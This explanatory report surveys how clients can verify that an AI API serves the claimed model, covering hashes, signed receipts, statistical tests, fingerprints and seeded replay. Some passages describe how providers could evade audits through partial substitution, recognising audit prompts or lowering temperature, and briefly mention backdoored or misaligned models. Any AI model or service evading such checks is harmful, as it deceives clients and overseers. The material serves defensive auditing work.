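# Trusting outputs from AI systems whose training and evaluation you cannot inspect

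## What the client sees and what would have to be shown

Most organisations that use large AI models do not run them. A company or government agency trains the model, keeps it on its own machines and answers requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send data to another and get a result back. In this report, the provider is the party that runs the model and returns its outputs to the client, which uses them but cannot inspect the model. The client has to rely on statements about which model it is dealing with, how the developer trained and tested it, and whether the system that answers today is the one that passed the tests. Statisticians, cryptographers, hardware engineers and AI safety researchers have all worked on ways to back such statements with evidence while keeping the model closed.

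A defence ministry might receive threat predictions from an ally's model. Each morning, its analysts send incident reports through the ally's API and ask how likely an attack on a certain port's control systems is within three days. The model returns a rating of "high", "medium" or "low" and a paragraph of reasons. The ministry has to decide whether to close the port without inspecting the model, which the ally will not share because a copy would reveal the ally's methods and perhaps some of the intelligence used to train it.

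### How a reply comes about

A model of this kind consists of an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of arithmetic, and its weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model may have a trillion weights. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one using a sampling rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

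Suppose that at the decisive word the ally's model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "high", 0.40 to "medium" and 0.05 to "low". The server draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.55 produces "high", one from 0.55 to 0.95 produces "medium", and a higher one produces "low". The draws come from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence, so anyone who has the seed can repeat them exactly. Providers also adjust the probabilities before the draw. Using a setting called temperature (T), they raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the chance of "high" in this example rises from 55% to about 65%, even though the model and the question are the same.

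Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. This saves memory and money, but the rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities. If the probability of "high" falls from 0.55 to 0.52, a random draw of 0.53 that used to give "high" now gives "medium". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the paragraph of reasons changes too.

Providers commonly put a hidden prompt before the client's text, with instructions on tone or subjects to avoid. Filters may block or rewrite a reply, and a router may choose among several models. The served system consists of all these parts together with the weights, the number format and the sampling rule.

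In symbols, a reply is

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the weights, x for the whole input that reaches the model, and r for the random numbers. F is everything else: the architecture, the number format, the sampling rule, the filters. The ministry knows y. It knows the part of x that its own analysts wrote, but not what the ally wrapped around it. It does not know W, it seldom knows r, and of F it knows what the documentation states. That leaves one equation with several unknowns, and a reply of "medium" is compatible with almost any model in existence.

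### Four claims

When the ally tells the ministry that a prediction "comes from our tested model", the sentence carries four separate claims:

- Identity: the named model answered.
- Execution: the provider ran it as stated, on the input the client sent, with the declared settings and nothing undeclared around it.
- Behaviour: the model has no harmful or hidden tendencies.
- Correctness: this answer is right.

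Identity concerns W, and execution concerns F, x and r. Behaviour concerns what the model does over all possible inputs, including untried ones. Correctness depends on whether a single y matches the world.

None of these claims implies the next. The right weights give poor replies if the server cuts off part of the prompt or sets the wrong temperature. A model with a backdoor (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present) still has that backdoor when it is run without error. A model with no bad tendencies can call an attack unlikely just before it happens because the incident reports contained too little information. Nor does a correct answer show that the earlier claims hold, since a cheaper model substituted for the right one could also have answered "high" on the right day.

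Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give a formal definition that covers the first two claims at once. They call it service integrity. Let S(x) be the distribution of replies that the service actually produces for an input x, and M\*(x) the distribution that the contracted model would produce under the published settings. The service has integrity on a workload if, for every x in it,

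D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where D is an agreed measure of distance between distributions and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. (A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens that the service really consumed.) The definition is about distributions, and a client sees single replies, which is why Zhou and colleagues conclude that a client looking only at individual outputs cannot detect a breach. M\* itself is taken as given. A service could meet the condition to the letter with a contracted model that was dangerous or usually wrong.

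### Cases where the claims came apart

The best-documented failures of identity come from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official API is not sold. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these services in research code. Among 2,113 papers with public code at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language-model API, 21 of them through a shadow service. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, repeated the search with each new address, and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Private individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

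The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. Fingerprinting, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to set questions, pointed to a different model from the one advertised at 11 of them. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that looked like Qwen2.5-7B. A buyer could easily have missed the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.61%. The gap is clear only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.44%.

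A few of the 11 mismatches pointed to a more expensive model in the same family as the one advertised (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini), which no seller would supply to save money. These may be due to careless routing or errors in the method, although the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints only 3% of the time in a controlled trial. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof. They infer nothing about intent and do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

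The worst drop in accuracy occurred where the identity check found no mismatch. Through Google's own API, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly. Each of the three shadow services answered only about 37% correctly, though all three had the fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash. They were therefore probably serving the right model with less than half the accuracy, and a ministry that had checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop. Nobody outside knows why it happened. The three services agreed with the official API on almost exactly the same share of questions (49.57% to 49.65%), which hints at a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a shared bad setting, but the audit could not establish one.

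Execution can also fail without anyone cheating. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any hosting company can serve them, and users complained that the same model worked better at some hosts than at others. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those from its own API. It checked tool calls, which are structured outputs that make another program do something, such as run a search. In the 15 November 2025 results for one K2 version, all 1,274 tool calls from the official API had the required format, compared with 911 of 1,266 (71.96%) from the host Together. Moonshot also scored how closely each host matched the official API in deciding when to call a tool. The host Nebius scored 50.60%, while repeated runs of the official API scored an average of 84% against each other, which shows how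 much disagreement chance alone produces.

Moonshot sells the API used as the standard of comparison, so it had an interest in the outcome. But its table suggests an innocent explanation for much of the gap. SGLang, a free program for serving models, scored 73.13% on format when Moonshot tested it directly, and four commercial hosts scored within about a point of that. These hosts probably ran standard software without the extra parts Moonshot had added to its own service.

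vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging Kimi K2 on another free serving program, vLLM, traces how such a fault arises. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, where Moonshot's API had produced 1,286. For security reasons vLLM dropped any formatting option that the model's files did not explicitly declare. One of the dropped options added the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without that cue the model simply carried on the user's text. After the engineer and Moonshot repaired this and a second formatting error, the count rose to 1,007. The weights had been right all along. Part of the remaining gap came from a component of Moonshot's service that restricts the model to the tools a request declares, and which vLLM lacked. The published weights, in other words, had never been the whole of what made the official API reliable.

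Moonshot AI's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings and calls the differences between third-party hosts and the company's own API "widespread". Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A large host can easily run them, but a small client may not bother.

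In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5. Within hours a developer routed the editor's traffic through a program on his own machine and found the model's identifier in a request. Cursor then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a company executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final product. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes the further training on code.

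People who asked for Composer 2 got Composer 2, but they lacked provenance, which is evidence of where a model came from and what was done to it. Provenance can matter a great deal to a client that bars certain suppliers or worries about flaws inherited from a base model. Composer 2's users got this evidence through a leaked label that Cursor could have renamed.

A related problem is that benchmark scores do not show where a model's parts came from. The South Korean government encountered this in its contest to build a national AI model. Naver Cloud, a leading candidate, acknowledged that its entry used the vision encoder (the part that turns images into numbers) of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Digital Today reported that the entry passed the benchmark tests but failed on originality. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)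 covers the government's announcement of the first-round results, in which Naver Cloud was eliminated.

A more serious accusation, still unproven, comes from the American company Anthropic, which claims that its competitors DeepSeek and Moonshot AI passed users' prompts on to its model, Claude. China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating (Dellinger, 2026, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*). If this is true, even using a developer's own API does not guarantee that the responses come from the developer's model.

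### Who would make a claim false

The ministry needs to check different things depending on whom it suspects. A provider that wants to cut costs may serve a different or cheaper model than the one it names, which is called model substitution, or may quantize the model more heavily than it admits. It will still keep the replies plausible, and it will not spend more on evading a check than it saves by cheating, so even occasional checks with a real penalty may be enough.

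Resellers between the client and the provider can swap the model or edit the questions and answers that pass through them, and a reseller that buys from another reseller may not know what it is selling. An intruder on the ally's server is worse in one respect, because the intruder can alter the weights, the software or individual replies while the ally still sincerely vouches for the system. The ally's good faith is therefore not evidence that the system is unaltered.

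A developer with hostile aims does the damage before anyone starts checking. If a contractor trained the model for the ally and planted a backdoor that makes it play down threats from one country, the ministry will get the named model, run exactly as stated, and still receive a wrong warning when it matters. The last possibility is that training left the model with tendencies its makers neither wanted nor noticed, so that it is misaligned without anyone having intended it. Zhou and colleagues sort adversaries into six classes, from ordinary users to providers and suppliers, all of them people or organisations. Security engineering mostly assumes adversaries of this kind, so it has much to offer against the first three possibilities and rather little when the model itself is the problem.

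### Hashes and commitments

Many of the technical remedies depend on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight in a model file gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string.

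This lets the ally commit to a model without showing it. On the day that independent evaluators test the model, the ally publishes a short commitment, c = H(W), which is the hash of the model's weights. A year later, an inspector with access to the server can hash the weights in use. If the result equals c, they are bit for bit the weights that the evaluators tested. The ministry learns nothing about the weights from c. A hash alone would not hide short or guessable content such as a hidden prompt, because anyone could hash likely prompts until one matched. To commit to a prompt, the ally should add a long secret random number s and publish the hash of the two together.

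A quantized copy of a model has an entirely different hash even if it behaves almost identically, so the ally has to commit to the exact version it will run. The more serious problem for the ministry is that it does not have W, so it cannot compute H(W). A dishonest provider can also attach the right c to a reply from the wrong model. Something has to tie the commitment to the computation that produced this particular reply. This could be an inspector, a mathematical proof, or attestation, which is a statement signed by hardware identifying the software loaded in a protected environment.

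*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement. The provider hashes the client's request and its own response, then signs the pair with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check. If a reseller secretly edits the reply, the signature no longer matches. Guan notes that the signature doesn't show whether the answer is true, whether there is a hidden prompt, or which weights the provider used. A provider that substituted a different model to cut costs could therefore still produce a valid signature for every reply.

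Like most of the stronger evidence, a receipt of this kind also requires a provider willing to issue it. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, clients or application developers can deploy 20 on their own, but none of these is a cryptographic or hardware mechanism. For service integrity, they found only one defence that a client can run alone, a statistical comparison of the service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. Where no such copy exists, as with the ally's secret model, the client can only check whether the service's replies have changed over time.

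## Testing an API from outside with statistics

To compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run, a client sends the same prompts to both. One pair of replies proves little, because sampling can make the same model give different replies to the same prompt. The client therefore collects many replies from each side and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

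The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. The client measures the distance between the two collections, then estimates how large it would tend to be by chance. One way is to pool all the replies, shuffle them, split them into two new piles and measure the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the client rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% significance level. An honest provider will then fail about one test in twenty. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions really differ.

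### Measuring the distance between two sets of replies

Long replies are awkward to compare because hardly any two are identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, get around this with a measure that gives partial credit. Their k(y, y′) counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), here written as a squared distance:

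MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the distribution of the reference copy's replies, and Q is the distribution of the API's replies. E stands for an average, y and y′ are two separate replies from P, and z and z′ are two from Q. The first two terms measure how similar replies from the same distribution are to each other, and the third measures how similar replies from P are to replies from Q. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

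Suppose the defence ministry did have a copy of its ally's model. The copy gives "high", "medium" and "low" the same probabilities as before (0.55, 0.40 and 0.05), while a cheaper model gives 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. For one-word replies, which either match or don't, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared differences in probability, which is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models. They used 25 prompts, each a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and had the model continue each snippet for up to 50 tokens. They drew about ten replies per prompt from the original model and as many from an altered version, which they had either quantized or watermarked (biased towards certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text). The median power was 77.4%, so the test missed a typical alteration almost one time in four.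 It detected all complete swaps of one model for another except some between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served Meta's Llama models. They ran Meta's published weights in two commonly accepted number formats, one with 32 bits and one with 16, and an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both versions. Eleven of the 31 failed. Testing an endpoint on one task cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The authors disclose this and state that they shared no results with any of the companies before publication.)

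Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one of them, the replies were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo's were. They were also more repetitive. When the model had to continue a reference to a book of interviews, three sampled replies all named the same publisher and the year 1988, while the reference copy's replies varied. An undisclosed cut in temperature could cause this, but so could several other changes, and the test does not identify the cause. It also does not measure harm, since on a set of programming problems the distance between two endpoints accounted for only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed.

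### When the provider swaps only some of the replies

A provider that expects to be tested can send most requests to the real model and only a share a of them to a cheaper one. If R is the cheaper model's distribution, the client sees

Q = (1 − a)P + aR

and therefore Q − P = a(R − P). Every difference in probability shrinks in proportion to a, and so does the distance between the distributions. (MMD² shrinks with a².) Chance variation in the measured frequencies falls only with the square root of the number of replies. To see a difference that is a times as large, the client needs 1/a² times as many replies.

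In the ministry's example, the cheaper model answers "high" 35% of the time instead of 55%. To detect this with 80% power at the 5% level, a client comparing the two percentages needs about 93 replies from each side. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one reply in five, the rate of "high" is 51%, and the client needs about 2,440 from each side. This is slightly more than the 25-fold increase the rule predicts, because percentages near 50 vary a little more by chance. For one reply in twenty, the rule predicts a 400-fold increase.

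Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured this loss of power on large Llama models. They mixed replies from an 8-bit version into those of the original and applied the MMD test. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the replies, power fell to about 5%. An honest provider fails the test equally often, so the test could not detect substitution at that level.

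The client needs fewer requests if the cheaper model often gives replies that the real one almost never gives, because a single such reply is then strong evidence of substitution. Suppose half of the cheaper model's replies are of this kind. With full substitution, five requests give at least a 95% chance of seeing one. With one reply in five swapped, it takes 29 requests, which is about six times as many rather than 25 times as many. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves that the number of requests needed grows with about 1/a in this favourable case and with 1/a² otherwise, where a is the fraction of replies swapped.

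IRIS asks for random numbers or strings, because language models are bad at producing them and each model's output is skewed differently. To test the method, researchers mixed real replies from 17 models to imitate a service that secretly substitutes one model for another. With 80 requests per audit, IRIS detected the substitution an average of 85% of the time when 30% of replies were substituted, and it wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, whose replies were too alike to separate well. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which a provider trying to save money unnoticed has good reason to substitute for each other.

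### Quantized copies

Heavy quantization is detectable from a model's text, but mild quantization mostly isn't. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers distinguish different models about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with Llama-3-70B answering 78.17% of a general knowledge test correctly and its 8-bit version 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either, since a hidden prompt can change the answer and models can seldom report their own number format correctly.

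Comparing replies word for word does not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling, so that the software always took the most probable token. Even then, no API matched a local copy on all 100 prompts, because of small numerical differences between machines.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence from software alone, since a change in the weights can shift them even when the text stays the same. But they too vary with the serving software and the chip, and the client needs the weights to know which values to expect. The provider can also withhold them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The team concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and looked to trusted hardware instead.

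The rank-based uniformity test gets more out of plain text by using the reference copy's probabilities to score it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, describe the procedure:

1. For each of 100 prompts, the client gets one reply from the API and 100 from the reference copy.
2. It scores every reply by how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood. (The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.)
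3. It notes where the API's reply falls among the 100 reference replies.
4. If the models are the same, that position is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last, so over 100 prompts the positions should spread evenly. The client tests whether they do.

A different model more often picks tokens to which the reference copy gives a low probability, and this pushes its replies towards one end. The provider sees each prompt only once, and the prompts come from real conversations, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic.

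Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted replies from zero to 100% and averaged their test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, it averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for the MMD test. Against the 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 16%. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against every alteration except 16-bit weights, so the two later teams are much more pessimistic about detecting 8-bit weights. For now, a provider can probably serve a 16-bit model at 8 bits, halving its memory use, with little risk that a text-only test of this size will detect the change, though the benchmark scores suggest that clients often lose little as a result.

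### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Clients can also save money by asking for very short replies. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100" through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A model's distribution of answers to ten such questions in four languages forms a fingerprint. The survey took 326,047 replies and cost $34.44.

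To check a service, the client compares the service's fingerprint with one from a trusted endpoint and accepts the claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, where the threshold is set so that the check wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts false ones. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions, which take about 120 one-word replies.

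These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. If a client checks 100 services and ten run the wrong model, a 7.3% error rate means it will catch about nine of the ten but also flag about seven of the 90 that run the right model. The false models in Bruckner's trials were other models from the survey, so the trials did not test quantized copies made to pass as the original. The method also excludes models that always reason at length before they answer, because their one-word answer depends on hidden text.

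Hosts that claim to serve the same model can also give different outputs. Among 34 pairs of such hosts, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Microsoft's Azure than through OpenAI's own API. Bruckner accuses nobody of fraud and lists harmless explanations, such as updated weights, permitted quantization and caching.

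### When an honest provider fails the test

A two-sample test compares whole served systems, so anything that changes the replies can make it reject the hypothesis that the systems are the same. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always flagged Mistral-7B on one Hugging Face service, while their own test showed little difference. The service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place and disrupted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. Once they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

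*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of hidden prompts by changing only the system prompt of five small open models, keeping the weights and settings fixed. The new prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. In these 15 trials, the MMD test reported a different model ten times (67%) and the rank-based test eight times (53%). With just the single space, the MMD test rejected three of the five models.

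Whether these are false accusations depends on the claim being tested. A provider that adds a hidden prompt is still using the same model, but is not running it as stated. Zhu and colleagues count it as a success that their test detects hidden prompts designed to unlock harmful behaviour. This sensitivity is useful to a client checking whether the whole service is as declared, but accusing a provider of swapping the weights requires other evidence.

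AgentProv gets such evidence from the model's choice of tools. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and makes a neutral request. Models' preferences among equivalent tools are stable and seldom change with the prompt. The auditor repeats the request 50 times in each of 20 situations, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares how often the model chooses each tool with the frequencies for the reference model. The 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never reported a difference when a model was compared with itself. It gave one false alarm in 15 trials with hidden prompts (7%), but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as high as 32%.

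Of nine live OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two and the MMD test accepted one. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent, which suggests a hidden prompt, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. AgentProv may therefore be right to accept more endpoints than the other tests, but outsiders don't know what the endpoints were running.

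Partial substitution also weakens this method, by about as much as the mixing formula predicts. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o entirely with GPT-4o-mini, the squared distance was 6.7 (in units of 0.00001), compared with 0.75 by chance between two samples of the real GPT-4o. For half substitution, the formula predicts about 2.2. They measured 2.5, and the service passed the test. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, a service passed with 60% of requests swapped. Wang and colleagues argue that a service gains less from cheating when it must still run the real model for so much of its traffic, but saving money on half of all requests could still be well worthwhile.

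*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) questions the use of a single reference. It studies coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a developer. The provider may legitimately change the sampling settings, add a system prompt or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine such configurations. With reasoning switched off, the MMD test, the rank-based test and IRIS rejected the honest service every time.

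Collecting more data makes false accusations more common. The difference between two honest configurations is real, so a good test will detect it given enough samples. When Lu and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour with the default configuration only, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the size of the audit. Widening the tolerance doesn't help either, because some permitted changes altered the agent's behaviour more than quantizing the model did. A tolerance wide enough to pass all the honest configurations caught only 26.3% of the substitutes.

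In CertClaim, the claim therefore includes a list of permitted configurations. The auditor records how the genuine model behaves in each one, working on coding tasks and answering separate probe questions. For each configuration g, the auditor combines all the evidence into a value p(g), which is small when that configuration explains the evidence badly. The test rejects the provider's claim only if

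max p(g) ≤ 0.05

where the maximum runs over the whole list. In other words, an honest service needs one permitted configuration that fits everything. A quantized model might match the coding habits of one configuration and the probe answers of another, and it still fails because neither explains both.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on eight claimed models. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The honest services include all permitted configurations.

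| Method | Other family | Same developer | Further trained | Quantized | Merged with a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 0.844 | 0.745 | 0.630 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Rank-based test | 0.588 | 0.713 | 0.549 | 0.447 | 0.433 |
| IRIS | 0.794 | 0.606 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.698 |
| AgentProv | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.555 | 0.626 |
| CertClaim | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.877 |

The older methods were not built for this task, and Lu and colleagues designed both the comparison and the method that won it. They had to rebuild AgentProv from its description, and their version wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration, where Wang and colleagues had found no false flags. CertClaim's false-positive rate was acceptable in all 18 experimental settings, but the standard was lenient enough to pass an observed rate of 7.1%. CertClaim also missed some models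 made by averaging the claimed model's weights with those of a sibling model.

Partial substitution is harder for CertClaim to detect too, but when a quarter of the traffic went to a substitute, one round of tasks still caught between 71% and 100% of the cheating services, depending on the claimed model. A provider might instead try to recognise the audit. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits that used invented tasks, but almost none that used real issues drawn from the same software projects as the ordinary requests. Auditors should therefore draw their tasks from real work.

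A client that negotiates such a contract should keep the list of configurations short, because each one added gives a dishonest provider another chance to pass the test.

### Models without a reference copy

The rank-based test requires the weights, so it works only for open models. Most of the other methods require only replies from a source that the client trusts. For a closed model bought through a reseller, that source can be the developer's own API. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's official endpoints as the source to test nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, and all nine passed. The result does not show whether the official endpoints run what OpenAI claims.

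Checks of memory and billing test how a service executes requests. They need no reference copy of the model, so a client could run them even on a model that nobody else has. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one API. In one test, the client states a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changes the subject, later revises the preference, and at the end asks the model to repeat it. A gateway that secretly cuts old messages to save tokens will often fail. The client can also count the tokens itself and compare the bill with the published prices. Among the ten gateways, they found silent model substitution, poor memory of earlier turns and charges that departed from the announced prices.

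To check which model it is being served, the ministry has only the ally's own service to compare with. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference distribution can come from the same API at an earlier date. The ministry could choose a few hundred old incident reports, keep them secret, collect many ratings of each on the first day, and repeat this every week. It would be better still if the independent evaluators recorded the reference replies while testing the model. The ally would then hand over a set of replies instead of the weights.

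According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin's review of earlier work, two methods that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026 make such monitoring cheaper. One tracks the average log-probability of a single token. The other uses "border inputs", prompts on which the most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so even a small change to the model can produce a different reply.

Weekly tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year from a service that never changed. A threshold of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every twenty years, but each test would need more replies. Even a real change might be only a software update or an added line in the prompt, so the ministry should ask the ally to announce changes in advance, and should collect a new baseline after each one. The tests will not detect a wrong model that the ally has served since the first day, because the baseline came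 from that same model.

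## Re-running part of the computation

Outside tests measure a service's average behaviour, but a party that holds the weights can check a single reply by running the model again on the same input and comparing the results. That party might be a customer using an open model, a second company that hosts it, or an auditor whom the provider trusts with a closed one. A rerun often gives a different reply even when nothing is wrong, so the verifier needs a way to tell harmless differences from real faults.

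### Why the same input gives different outputs

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number in a model and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

Chips add long lists of numbers by splitting them into groups. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, set the grouping to suit the amount of work. A server usually processes many clients' requests together in a batch, and the grouping can change with the batch's size. A client's reply therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason services give varying replies to the same prompt. A different chip or software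 version can also change the order of addition.

The laboratory sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different versions of the reply. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

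Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With them, all 1,000 replies were identical, though a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Engineers have since reported very different slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) measured a loss of up to 74% of a server's output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for exact repeatability slowed ten others in the same batch and cut total output by 56%. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *Detent* (2026) presents a method that runs at nearly normal speed. For replies to repeat exactly, the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results must also give the kernels the same input every time, as *Vosti* (2026) points out.

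Batch-invariant kernels alone do not make two different types of chip give identical results. A verifier using different hardware from the provider's has to tolerate small differences or reproduce the provider's rounding.

### Replaying the random draws

*DiFR* ("divergence from reference"; Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check, Token-DiFR, that tolerates small differences. It relies on sampling being predictable to anyone who has the seed.

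A model's raw output is a score for every token, called a logit, which software can convert into a probability. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token comes up with the right probability. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed.
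2. The provider generates its reply as usual.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. Since it already has the whole reply, it can compute the logits for all positions in parallel, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the text.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers and finds the token that its own copy would have picked.
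5. It scores the provider's token by how far its total falls short of the winner's.
6. It caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand from runs that it knows to be honest.

In symbols, the score for one token is

δ = [ℓ(v) + T·g(v)] − [ℓ(t) + T·g(t)]

where t is the provider's token, v is the verifier's, ℓ is the logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

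Suppose an auditor had the weights of the ally's model, which gives "high" a probability of 0.55 and "medium" 0.40. Their logits, taken here as the logarithms of the probabilities, are −0.60 and −0.92. The seed adds 0.30 to "high" and 0.55 to "medium", so the totals are −0.30 and −0.37 and the genuine model returns "high". With the same seed, a quantized copy that gives probabilities of 0.52 and 0.43 has totals of −0.35 and −0.29, so it returns "medium". If the ally ran that copy, the auditor's replay of the genuine model would return "high" and give the ally's "medium" a score of 0.07, the gap between the genuine model's two totals. Harmless rounding can also cause a gap this small, so a single such token is weak evidence of a substitution, but a gap of 3 would be much harder to explain by rounding.

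Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Over 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the verifier's. A 300-token batch from a 4-bit copy scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. They report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit copies, which the outside tests mostly missed.

The shared seed also makes it harder for a provider to disguise a quantized model. The provider can lower the quantized model's temperature until its tokens look as probable, on average, as those of the real model. This evaded a check based on average probability, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because to evade it the provider would have had to match the individual draws.

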